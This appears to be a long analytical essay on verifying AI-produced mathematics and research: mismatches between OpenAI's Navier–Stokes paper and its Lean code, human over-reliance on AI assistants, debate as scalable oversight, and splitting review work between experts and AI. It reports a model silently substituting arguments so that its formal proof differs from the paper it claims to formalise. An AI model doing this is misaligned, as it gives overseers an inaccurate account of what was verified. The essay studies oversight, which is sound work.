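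Meta's attempt to translate 26 mathematics textbooks, announced in spring 2026, suggests that AI systems are not yet reliable readers of this kind. The resulting library had about 500,000 lines of Lean and 45,000 verified declarations. Other AI systems did most of the checking that the translations were faithful. A few knowledgeable Lean users soon found serious errors that both Lean and the AI checkers had let through. One user checked a book in which, according to Meta's paper, 56% of the target statements had a formal version, and could not find a single accurate one. Another said that the successes in an algebraic geometry book were exactly the results that Lean's community library already contained. Bastounis and colleagues quote these comments from an online discussion, which was not a systematic audit.

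### The paper and the formal proof don't match

The same study, led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and published on 6 October, is mostly about the third question. It starts with a simple, true claim: if p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, then p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of it, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked Astra to write this argument in Lean, but it returned a correct proof with the right factors.

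An AI system that has to keep revising its Lean code until it compiles has a strong incentive to replace a bad argument in the original proof with a good one. A student would be pleased with the correction, but it defeats the purpose of checking whether the original proof was right. The system may also replace a good argument with a different one that is easier to write in Lean.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and described two differences. The first is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns an equation that takes one function as input and has another as its solution. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of the solution, which measure how sharply it varies, using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5. A bound that needs fewer derivatives is stronger, so the formal proof establishes less than the paper claims.

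The paper's argument works by splitting the functions into waves and counting powers of the frequency k:

- With m + 4 derivatives under control, the input's wave at frequency k has a size of at most about |k|^−(m+4).
- Solving the equation can multiply that by |k|.
- Taking m derivatives can multiply it by |k|^m.

The result is |k|⁻³. In two dimensions, the number of waves with a frequency of about r grows in proportion to r, so the sum over all waves behaves like the sum of r × r⁻³ = 1/r², which is finite. The paper's stronger bound therefore seems to be right. The Lean code uses an extra derivative to sum a slightly different series, with a fourth power in place of the third.

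The other difference is more substantial. To show that two solutions with the same starting conditions must be identical, the paper puts a limit on the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region. Its argument for that limit relies on a theorem from the earlier literature. The Lean code avoids the theorem by using a longer argument, and its limit has an extra term that depends on how steeply the difference between the solutions varies. Perhaps Astra did this because a Lean proof can't cite a theorem from a book until somebody has proved it in Lean.

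None of this shows that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues explicitly say they don't claim it is. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. That is plausible, especially since one model found the proof and another wrote the Lean code. But if so, the main point stands, because the computer has checked only one of the proofs, and not the one that mathematicians are trying to read.

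OpenAI described the code as a formalization of the "results" in the paper, which is fair if "results" means the main theorem. But Lemma 8.6 is also a result in the paper, and a mathematician who used it in another project might assume that Lean had verified it. So the 166 pages need the same refereeing as any other paper. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, told a meeting at the Royal Society in late October that AI companies are doing only one part of the job.

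The comparison itself is an odd mixture of human and AI work. The researchers published exchanges in which they told Astra that they were worried about each passage and asked it to point out discrepancies. Astra found the first in 3 minutes and 24 seconds and the second in 3 minutes and 8 seconds. The researchers call their own checking of the two texts delicate and highly time-consuming. So the model could detect that the translation was unfaithful, even though it was the same model that OpenAI had used to write the Lean version. This resembles the Aurex experiment, where models often named a flaw when their only task was to review the claim. (The questions were leading, and a model that hears about a suspected mistake may report one whether or not it exists, so the human check was still necessary.)

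The study also argues that no program can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. The argument uses an infinite list of equations like x + y = n, but more complicated. To know whether "the smallest n with no solution" exists for one of these equations, a program may have to search through infinitely many values of n, and through infinitely many possible solutions for each n. Work on Hilbert's tenth problem implies that no program can decide this for every equation on the list, even if an oracle could tell it whether any given program will ever stop (the halting problem).

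This worst-case limit rules out a translator that is always right and never declines to answer, but it doesn't rule out one that is right about nearly every paper mathematicians write. Human translators have no known way to avoid it either. The errors in the Navier–Stokes code and in Meta's textbooks were much more ordinary, and better checking could have caught them.

### Did OpenAI solve the right problem?

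Even if the formal statement perfectly matches the prize problem, it could still fail to match what mathematicians wanted to know. Under Charles Fefferman's official description of the problem, from 2000, proving any one of four statements wins the prize.

| Statement | Where the fluid is | External force | What it says |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of space | None | The flow always stays smooth |
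| B | A repeating pattern | None | The flow always stays smooth |
| C | All of space | Allowed | The flow can break down |
| D | A repeating pattern | Allowed | The flow can break down |

OpenAI proved C and D. C allows a force and A doesn't, so C isn't quite the opposite of A, though most people would read it that way. A and C could both be true.

Howlett (2026) explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had wanted to know whether a fluid with no external force could blow up through its own motion. Ten days after OpenAI's announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that the blow-up in OpenAI's solution disappears when the external force is removed, so nobody can extend the method to the unforced case without a completely new idea. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago accepts that OpenAI has answered the Clay Institute's question, but says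 that "the most important problem is unsolved."

Córdoba defends the version with a force, arguing that every fluid we know of is subject to one. But a force like gravity is very different from the precisely designed one in OpenAI's proof, and the critics seem right that this version tells us less about real fluids. Still, Fefferman and the Clay Institute allowed a force, so the agents answered the question as written, and OpenAI clearly disclosed the force in its announcement. The result may have made the original question more interesting, since few people had considered that the equations might blow up only when something pushes on the fluid.

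Formal checking could not have produced this objection, because the Lean proof of C was correct and C is the statement in the prize rules. To object, someone had to know why mathematicians had been interested in the problem for 90 years.

### The Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI handled its next prize problem, on Yang–Mills theory, differently. Physicists use the equations of this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. Woit (2026), in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, quotes OpenAI's announcement of 26 October that its models produced a written proof of existence on 9 September and finished the Lean version on 16 October. The models have not proved the mass gap.

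OpenAI gave the 1,147-page written proof to a committee of five physicists under David Gross and let them decide what to do with it. The committee kept it private, although a group of mathematicians that OpenAI had set up to advise it on releasing results called for immediate publication. On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. The committee published the code but not the written proof, which its members said they "do not claim to fully understand".

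By late November, after more criticism, they had also released the manuscript. Peter Woit teaches mathematics at Columbia University and often criticises hype in physics on his blog. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he writes that the committee's assessments of the pure Yang–Mills material mainly check whether the Lean code matches the written claims. The assessments of some further material on more complicated theories were highly incomplete.

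The committee said it had a responsibility to check an important claim before distributing it. But OpenAI publicized the claim in the meantime, which weakens that argument. One of Woit's commenters compared this to a preprint server posting the title and abstract of an extraordinary paper and withholding the rest. The Navier–Stokes paper was confusing, but it was public, so Hansen's group could compare it with the code and report the differences within a month. For the first two weeks after the Yang–Mills announcement, outsiders had neither the paper nor the code.

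Here too, there is a dispute about whether the right thing was proved. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit argues that OpenAI's result is of a type that the official problem description excludes. The usual way to construct such a theory is to build a series of increasingly accurate approximations to it. A "compactness" argument shows that some of these approximations must approach a limit, but it may reveal little about that limit. In the problem description, Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten say that this doesn't count unless the proof also establishes properties of the limit, such as the mass gap and the standard axioms. Woit thinks OpenAI's proof doesn't establish enough of these properties.

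His quotation from the rules is a serious point, but Jaffe is on the committee that approved the result, and Witten told Mint that it was a "very important milestone". Both presumably know what they meant by the rules. Specialists have to judge whether the proof establishes enough about the limit, because a million lines of code can compile even if it doesn't. By late November they had not settled the question in public.

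Woit reports that within hours of the code's release, other groups had AI agents turning it back into readable mathematics. This may well help people follow the proof, but it also creates another translation that somebody has to check. Bastounis and colleagues warn that checking it is as hard as checking the original translation.

### How long does it take an expert to check?

AI systems have made some parts of checking much faster. Astra could read the relevant parts of a long paper and a large body of code in about three minutes, and Lean can check every step of a proof that nobody has time to read. But neither makes it faster to understand a result well enough to notice that it is the wrong result. Silvestre could say what was missing from OpenAI's result because he knows the subject, and OpenAI can't give other people that knowledge by running more agents.

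He and colleagues (2026) gave a paper the title *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. The peer review study by Kim and colleagues, which found that AI criticisms of papers are often better than human ones, lets us estimate the human half of that comparison. The scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms:

469 × 60 / 2,960 ≈ 9.5 minutes per criticism

The average AI review in that study contained 4.2 criticisms, so an expert would need about 40 minutes to check them. *BMJ* reviewers spend about two hours on a paper. Having an expert check every AI criticism would therefore take about a third as much expert time as getting another human review.

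Forty minutes is probably too low an estimate for someone who checks only one review. The scientists spent nearly six hours on each paper and judged about 36 criticisms of it, so the time they spent reading the paper was spread over all 36. Someone who opens an unfamiliar paper to check only four criticisms has to do much of the same reading.

Even if each check took 40 minutes, checking one AI review for every paper submitted to AAAI's 2026 conference would take about 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work for one person. The people checking also have to come from the right fields, since it took a particle physicist to explain why the CERN criticism didn't matter.

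There is no comparable figure for mathematics, but the number of claims is growing quickly. A few weeks before the Yang–Mills announcement, OpenAI released solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. The October announcement also included a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard some computing problems are that hundreds of papers rely on. If the disproof is right, someone will have to work out which of those papers need to change.

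The people who posed a question are often the best judges of an answer to it. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had AI agents research questions that other researchers had already worked on, and those researchers rejected the agents' results. OpenAI seems to have had the same idea about the Exponential Time Hypothesis, since the group it asked to examine and explain the disproof includes the scientists who proposed the hypothesis. It released the AI's output publicly at the same time, so other experts don't have to wait for the group to finish.

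## Does an AI assistant make a human checker more accurate or more credulous?

Experts are short of time, so many now check claims with an AI assistant that suggests an answer and explains it. The expert may learn something if the answer is right, but a wrong answer is one more false claim to catch. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it. In several experiments, an assistant caused over-reliance and still raised people's average accuracy.

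### An invented brain disease

Bastien Le Guellec and colleagues had 41 doctors diagnose brain MRI scans with help from a language model. The researchers had altered the model's instructions so that its top suggestion was "neurocadmiumatosis", a disease they had made up. Eighteen of the doctors (44%) added it to their own lists of possible diagnoses (山下, 2026, *AIが生成した“存在しない病名”、研修医の44％が信用 見抜けた医師との差は？*).

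The article's headline says that 44% of trainees believed in the disease, but the 41 doctors included experienced ones, and experience made all the difference. Of the 26 doctors with six months or less of training in neuroradiology, 18 listed the disease (69%). None of the 15 with more training did. If experience didn't matter, the chance of all 18 coming from the less experienced group would be less than one in 100,000. (Fifteen people is still a small group, and a true rate of up to about 18% among experienced doctors would be compatible with the result.)

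The experienced doctors probably benefited from inferring that something they had never heard of wasn't real, the same inference that led ChatGPT to deny the raid on Venezuela. If a neuroradiologist has never heard of a disease that supposedly shows up on brain scans, that is good evidence that it doesn't exist. A beginner hasn't heard of many real diseases, so not recognizing a name is very weak evidence.

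The doctors who listed neurocadmiumatosis, a made-up disease, did not fully believe in it. Fifteen of the 18 kept the correct diagnosis in first place and put the made-up one second or third. Their median confidence in it was 37%, compared with 80% for their first choice. That is still far too high, and might be enough for a doctor to order a pointless test.

The assistant also raised the doctors' overall accuracy from 52% to 61%, and those who accepted the false disease improved as much as those who rejected it. A hospital that measured only accuracy would have concluded that the assistant worked, without noticing that some doctors had accepted a false disease.

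Experience offers less protection when the wrong answer is an ordinary one. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with an AI suggestion for each. The suggestions used a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, and 12 were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers' share fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. Every suggestion was a category that radiologists use daily, so they could not reject any of them as unfamiliar.

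Teaching doctors about AI does not seem to solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. Those randomly assigned suggestions with serious errors scored significantly lower than those given error-free ones. But all the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

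### Explanations that help only when they are right

An earlier experiment measured the benefit and the harm separately. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers, and half were false. Each participant judged 20 claims with one of five kinds of help. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which had read the relevant Wikipedia passages and was right about 78% of the claims.

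The table shows how often people judged correctly, depending on whether ChatGPT's explanation had the right answer.

| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| An explanation for each answer | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. Checking a claim took about one minute with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. They also spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have noticed the errors.

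People who rejected a wrong explanation often did so because it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim about a man's death and burial false, then gave facts that showed it was true. Readers can spot such a contradiction without knowing the subject, but they can't catch a wrong explanation this way if it is consistent. Newer models presumably contradict themselves less often, which would leave readers with fewer clues.

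On these figures, if the assistant is right with probability p, a reader using it is right with probability 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p), which is more than p only when p is below about 0.73. Above that point, the reader overrules more right answers than wrong ones and would be more accurate accepting them all. Si's assistant was just above it, at 78%, and the readers it helped scored 74%.

### Citations make good and bad advice more persuasive

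Citations should help, because the reader can compare an answer with its source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) with CORA, an assistant that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw CORA's answer with its citations, rated whether each citation supported that answer, and could change their own.

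Human checkers' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw an AI assistant's advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Their use of the advice depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported it.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong at first: doctor switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
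| CORA wrong, doctor right at first: doctor gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

A citation that seemed supportive was associated with a 43-point increase in switching when CORA was right and a 57-point increase when it was wrong. Such citations seem to have made the doctors more willing to accept advice but no better at telling good advice from bad.

Paying attention to citations is still reasonable. When most of the doctors rating a question agreed that a citation supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. But the few wrong answers with citations that seem to support them are the ones that mislead doctors. The comparison was also not randomised, since the doctors rated the citations themselves. A doctor who was already inclined to accept a wrong answer may have judged its citation too generously, in which case the citation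 did not cause the mistake.

AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a similar pattern in chest imaging. Better explanations from a model made readers less likely to reject its correct suggestions and more likely to accept its incorrect ones. Expertise reduced the acceptance of incorrect suggestions more than confidence alone did.

In the CORA study, doctors made more mistakes by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice. They kept 61 wrong answers when CORA had offered the right one, and lost 17 right answers by deferring to CORA when it was wrong. The counts also imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%), so the doctors would have scored about five points higher by copying it every time.

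### Is a person with an AI better than either alone?

This turns out to be typical. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly:

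g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation

Human-AI combinations did better than people working alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 would be a loss of 2.3 points.

The loss came from tasks where people chose between fixed options (−0.27), as they usually do when judging a claim. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, combinations gained 0.19. Only 34 results came from creation tasks, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

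Whether the person or the AI was more skilled mattered even more. When people did better alone than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did better alone, adding a person lowered its performance (g = −0.54). The first two rows of this table come from an experiment in their collection that used the same interface and equally accurate AI advice for different tasks. The other rows come from the studies by Si and colleagues and Chanda and colleagues.

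| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Judging claims from Wikipedia | 59% | 78% | 74% |
| Answering dermatology questions | 71% | 87.5% | 83% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. Somebody who knows birds can tell when the AI has misidentified one, while most people don't know how to recognize a fake hotel review. The Lille results fit this explanation, as does a study of 12 readers of brain scans reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much*, in which a language model helped readers less the more experience they had. The people who gain most from an assistant are therefore often the least able to catch its mistakes.

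Comparing the combination with whichever of the human or the AI does better alone is a little harsh. Researchers identify the better one after seeing the results, so luck slightly inflates the score the combination has to beat. An organisation checking a new kind of claim may not know in advance whether to trust its staff or its software. Neither explanations nor the AI's stated confidence made a significant difference on average, which is surprising given how much explanations affected people's answers in the study by Si and colleagues. Explanations and confidence ratings may help when they are right and do harm when they are wrong, so that the effects cancel out.

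Newer experiments have not reversed the result. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents update with little human involvement, estimates the loss at −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). The two intervals overlap, so the loss has not necessarily grown. But as AI systems improve, the AI is better alone on more tasks, and those are the tasks where adding a person has done the most harm.

Trials with doctors have also had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a second trial, on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In meta-analyses from 2026, doctors with a language model did better than those without one on several diagnostic measures, but the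 benefit varied widely and the risk of publication bias was substantial.

### Does AI help people check research?

In most of these experiments, the assistant gave an answer and the person decided whether to accept it. Checking a published study is more open-ended, since nobody tells the checker where to look for an error.

In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility in Quantitative Social Science* (2025), Abel Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. The teams tried to reproduce the results of published papers and looked for errors in them. Some teams worked without AI, some could use it as they liked, and the rest had to let the AI do the work with as little guidance as possible.

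Human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced results about equally often, but the human-only teams found 0.7 more major errors per team. AI-led teams had a success rate in reproducing results 57 percentage points below that of the human-only teams, and found 1.1 fewer major errors per team.

Access to an assistant seems to have made the researchers worse at finding serious mistakes, but the experiment does not show why. They may have spent time on prompts instead of reading the code, or they may have stopped looking because the AI's report mentioned no serious mistakes. In the second case, the AI would have caused misses by omission, without anyone accepting a false statement from it.

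The AI-led result is out of date, at least for reproduction. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes a system that writes and runs code, then sends any errors or mismatched results back to the model for another attempt. The benchmark CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce published results, and *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) treats it as saturated, meaning that the best agents score close to the maximum. It is less clear whether the gap in finding major errors has closed. Rerunning an analysis has a definite end point, but an agent can reproduce a table perfectly without noticing that the analysis was inappropriate.

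A different kind of assistance worked better at the ICLR conference in 2025. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), Nitya Thakkar and colleagues describe a system that commented on referees' reviews, pointing out vague criticisms, apparent misunderstandings of the paper and rude remarks. Other models checked the comments before anyone saw them. The conference sent feedback on more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews, and the referees were free to ignore it.

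About 27% of the referees who received feedback revised their reviews. They adopted more than 12,000 suggestions, and their reviews grew by an average of 80 words. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. Referees in the feedback group also had longer discussions with authors afterwards.

This design leaves little room for over-reliance, because the referees had already read the paper and formed an opinion, and the system commented only on how well they had supported it. A vague complaint about "missing baselines" might become a request for two named comparisons, which the author can answer. However, a more specific review isn't necessarily more accurate. The trial measured whether reviews became clearer and more useful to authors. It didn't use papers with planted errors, so it can't show whether the referees missed fewer errors.

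### Two models argue in front of a judge

One way to try to keep an assistant from misleading a person who knows less than it does is to add a second assistant to argue against it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two models argue for opposite answers and try to expose each other's mistakes, and a judge who knows less than either model picks the winner. The researchers hoped that defending a lie would be harder than refuting it.

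Suppose two models disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has time to look at only one of them.

1. Each model states a total for the first half of the list and a total for the second half.
2. Because they disagree about the whole sum, they must disagree about at least one half.
3. They repeat the process on that half, which leaves 256 numbers in dispute, then 128, and so on.
4. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge looks it up.

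The honest model can lead the judge to the dishonest model's lie, wherever it is. This works only if the honest model knows where the error is and the dispute ends at something the judge can check.

Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with questions about long stories. Each question had two possible answers, and one debater argued for each. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. Software marked whether the debaters' quotations from the story were genuine.

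| Judge | Without a debate | With a debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 76% |

Debate made both human and model judges 28 points more accurate. People were 12 points more accurate than the models both before and after the debate, so they don't seem to have made better use of the arguments. Khan and colleagues also found that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, evidently because persuasive skill helped the side with the truth more than the other side.

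Any judge in this test would have gained something from hearing about a story they couldn't read. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Zachary Kenton and colleagues, 2024) therefore added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and images, with weaker language models as judges. It compared debate with two alternatives, letting the judge answer alone and "consultancy", in which one model argues for an answer and the judge can question it.

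Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer, right or wrong. It also beat judging alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. The results were mixed when the judge had all the information but was less capable than the debaters. A judge who can't follow a piece of algebra may not be able to follow a dispute about it. Stronger debaters still helped, though less than in earlier work.

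People checking factual claims may also already have opinions about them, unlike judges asked about a story they haven't read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and people sceptical of those views to judge factual claims about it. Judges who heard an AI debate were about 10 percentage points more accurate than those who heard a single AI adviser. Debate improved accuracy by 15.2 points for people with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7 points for the sceptics, who were more in need of correction.

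Rahman and colleagues also tested language models as judges. Models told to play people with particular beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for models with no assigned character. In Khan's experiment, humans did better than models, but Rahman's models were newer and the task was different. COVID-19 was also familiar to the models, which had probably read a great deal about it in training.

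### When does hearing both sides help?

The last row of the table from Si and colleagues gives results for something close to debate, with one argument per side and no replies. When ChatGPT's single explanation would have been wrong, showing people both sides raised their accuracy from 35% to 56%. When it would have been right, showing both sides lowered their accuracy from 87% to 73%. Because ChatGPT was usually right, showing both sides lowered accuracy overall, to about 69% when the two cases are weighted by how common they were.

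We can work out when the trade would be a good one. Two-sided explanations beat a single one when:

0.73p + 0.56(1 − p) > 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p)

This is true only if p, the chance that the single explanation is right, is below 0.6. In Kenton's main comparison, p was 0.5 because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half of the time, which is part of why debate looks good there. That assumption is sensible for someone who fears that an AI system is trying to deceive them, but it is too pessimistic for a doctor whose assistant is right seven times out of eight. That doctor would lose some accuracy if a second model made a clever case for the wrong diagnosis each time.

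In another test, Kenton and colleagues let the models choose which answer to defend. Judges were still less likely to accept a wrong answer after a debate than after a consultancy, so the benefit of debate when the adviser is wrong does not depend on researchers assigning it a wrong answer to defend.

Whether the judge can verify anything probably matters as much. The study by Si and colleagues included the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. ChatGPT wrote one explanation supporting the claim and another refuting it, which ranked him fifth. Both cited Wikipedia, and a reader with only the two explanations had no way to choose between them. The software in Khan's experiment would have marked the genuine quotation.

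A judge who can't check the claims has to go by how convincing each side sounds. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate real money. An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate.

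That seems to contradict Khan's finding that more persuasive debaters led judges to the truth, but the two setups differed. Participants in Hackenburg's 2025 study talked to one AI system, with nobody to point out its inaccuracies. Khan's judges heard two equally persuasive debaters on opposing sides and could see which quotations were real. Persuasive skill can mislead a judge when only one side has it, or when the judge can't tell which side is making things up.

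Even two skilled and honest debaters can miss the same error. The models in the Aurex experiment hardly ever recognised that the advertising campaign's p-value was impossible. If two of them debated whether to believe the analyst, they might argue about the other sources and never mention the p-value. The invented brain disease would be a much better subject for a debate, because the model arguing against it could tell the trainee to look for a single published case, which the trainee could do.

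## How should checking be divided between people and AI systems?

An organisation with a few experts and many AI reviewers could give each the tasks they do best, send people only the cases where the AI is unsure, or choose checkers who make different mistakes. It can combine these methods, but each relies on an assumption that may be false. The first assumes that the organisation knows who is good at what, the second that the AI's confidence reflects its accuracy, and the third that the checkers' mistakes really do differ.

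### Giving each the work they do best

The earlier results suggest dividing the checking according to what each reviewer does well. AI reviewers are good at laborious checks, such as comparing an equation with the code, while experts know their field's conventions and why the question was asked.

The AI conference AAAI tried something close to this for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI review contained no score or recommendation, and it didn't replace a human reviewer. The system checked each paper in five stages, each for a different kind of fault. It could run programs to test calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The system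 produced all the reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper.

The system's developers tested it by planting 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The table compares the share of these errors that the system found with the share found by a model given a single prompt.

| Type of error | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story (how the paper frames its problem) | 35% | 67% |
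| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluation | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance (how it relates to earlier work) | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The system did best on correctness and worst on significance, as expected from the split. The stage devoted to significance found 53% of the significance errors, but the final review mentioned only 45%, so the system left out some problems it had found. No human reviewers took the test, so it can't show that people would have done better on significance.

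The conference also surveyed authors, reviewers and the senior members who oversee them, and received 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points that nobody had considered. They were rated worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38) and for making technical errors of their own (by 0.22). Among the reviewers and senior members, 47% agreed that the AI had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty and importance poorly.

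All this supports the split, but the respondents volunteered and knew which reviews came from the AI. Authors were also more enthusiastic than reviewers, perhaps because a review without a score is less of a threat to a paper. Only 14% of the reviewers and senior members said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper. (AAAI is not alone in this. Kim and colleagues mention that the journal *NEJM AI* is trying out AI reviewers in its "Fast Track" process.)

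It isn't clear whether people or AI systems should check for some kinds of error, such as omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave them to several leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. Seven of the errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. These results don't show that people notice omissions more often, and a busy referee can easily overlook a missing paragraph. A list of what the paper should contain would probably help both people and AI systems.

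Dividing checking by task also works only if people are better at some tasks and AI systems at others. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on eight sets of questions, ranging from graduate-level science to detecting deception. The model did better on seven. On the eighth, the majority vote of the human raters was right on 50 of 60 questions and the model on 49. Giving each set to whichever side was better would therefore have produced only one more correct answer out of 952 than using the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, but sorting by subject couldn't identify those questions. However, the raters were recruited from an online platform, and the argument for dividing work by strength mostly concerns experts.

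### Sending people the cases the AI is unsure about

Google DeepMind tested a way to find such questions one at a time. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) took 1,918 sentences from answers that the company's Gemini model had given users. High-quality human raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and those labels served as the standard.

The researchers built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence. They took its most common verdict as its answer and the share of valid runs that gave this verdict as its confidence.

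The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual people were right on 75.1%, and a majority vote of about five people on 80.6%. But there were 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On those, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. Sending those sentences to people and accepting the AI's verdict on the rest gives:

87.7 + (280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 89.3%

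People had to check only 15% of the sentences to produce that gain. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, which slightly inflates the result, but a range of other thresholds also gave better results than the AI alone.

This kind of routing can't catch the AI's errors on sentences above the threshold, because no person looks at them. In the same figures, the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, and about 125 of those were above the threshold. Even if people had judged all 280 doubtful sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been 93.5%.

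### Which kinds of help made people over-rely

Jain and colleagues then gave raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table shows how the main versions changed raters' accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences, compared with no help.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better | No clear change |
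| Verdict alone | Better | No clear change |
| Quotations and reasoning, no verdict | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| The same, plus confidence | Better | Worse |
| Arguments for two opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

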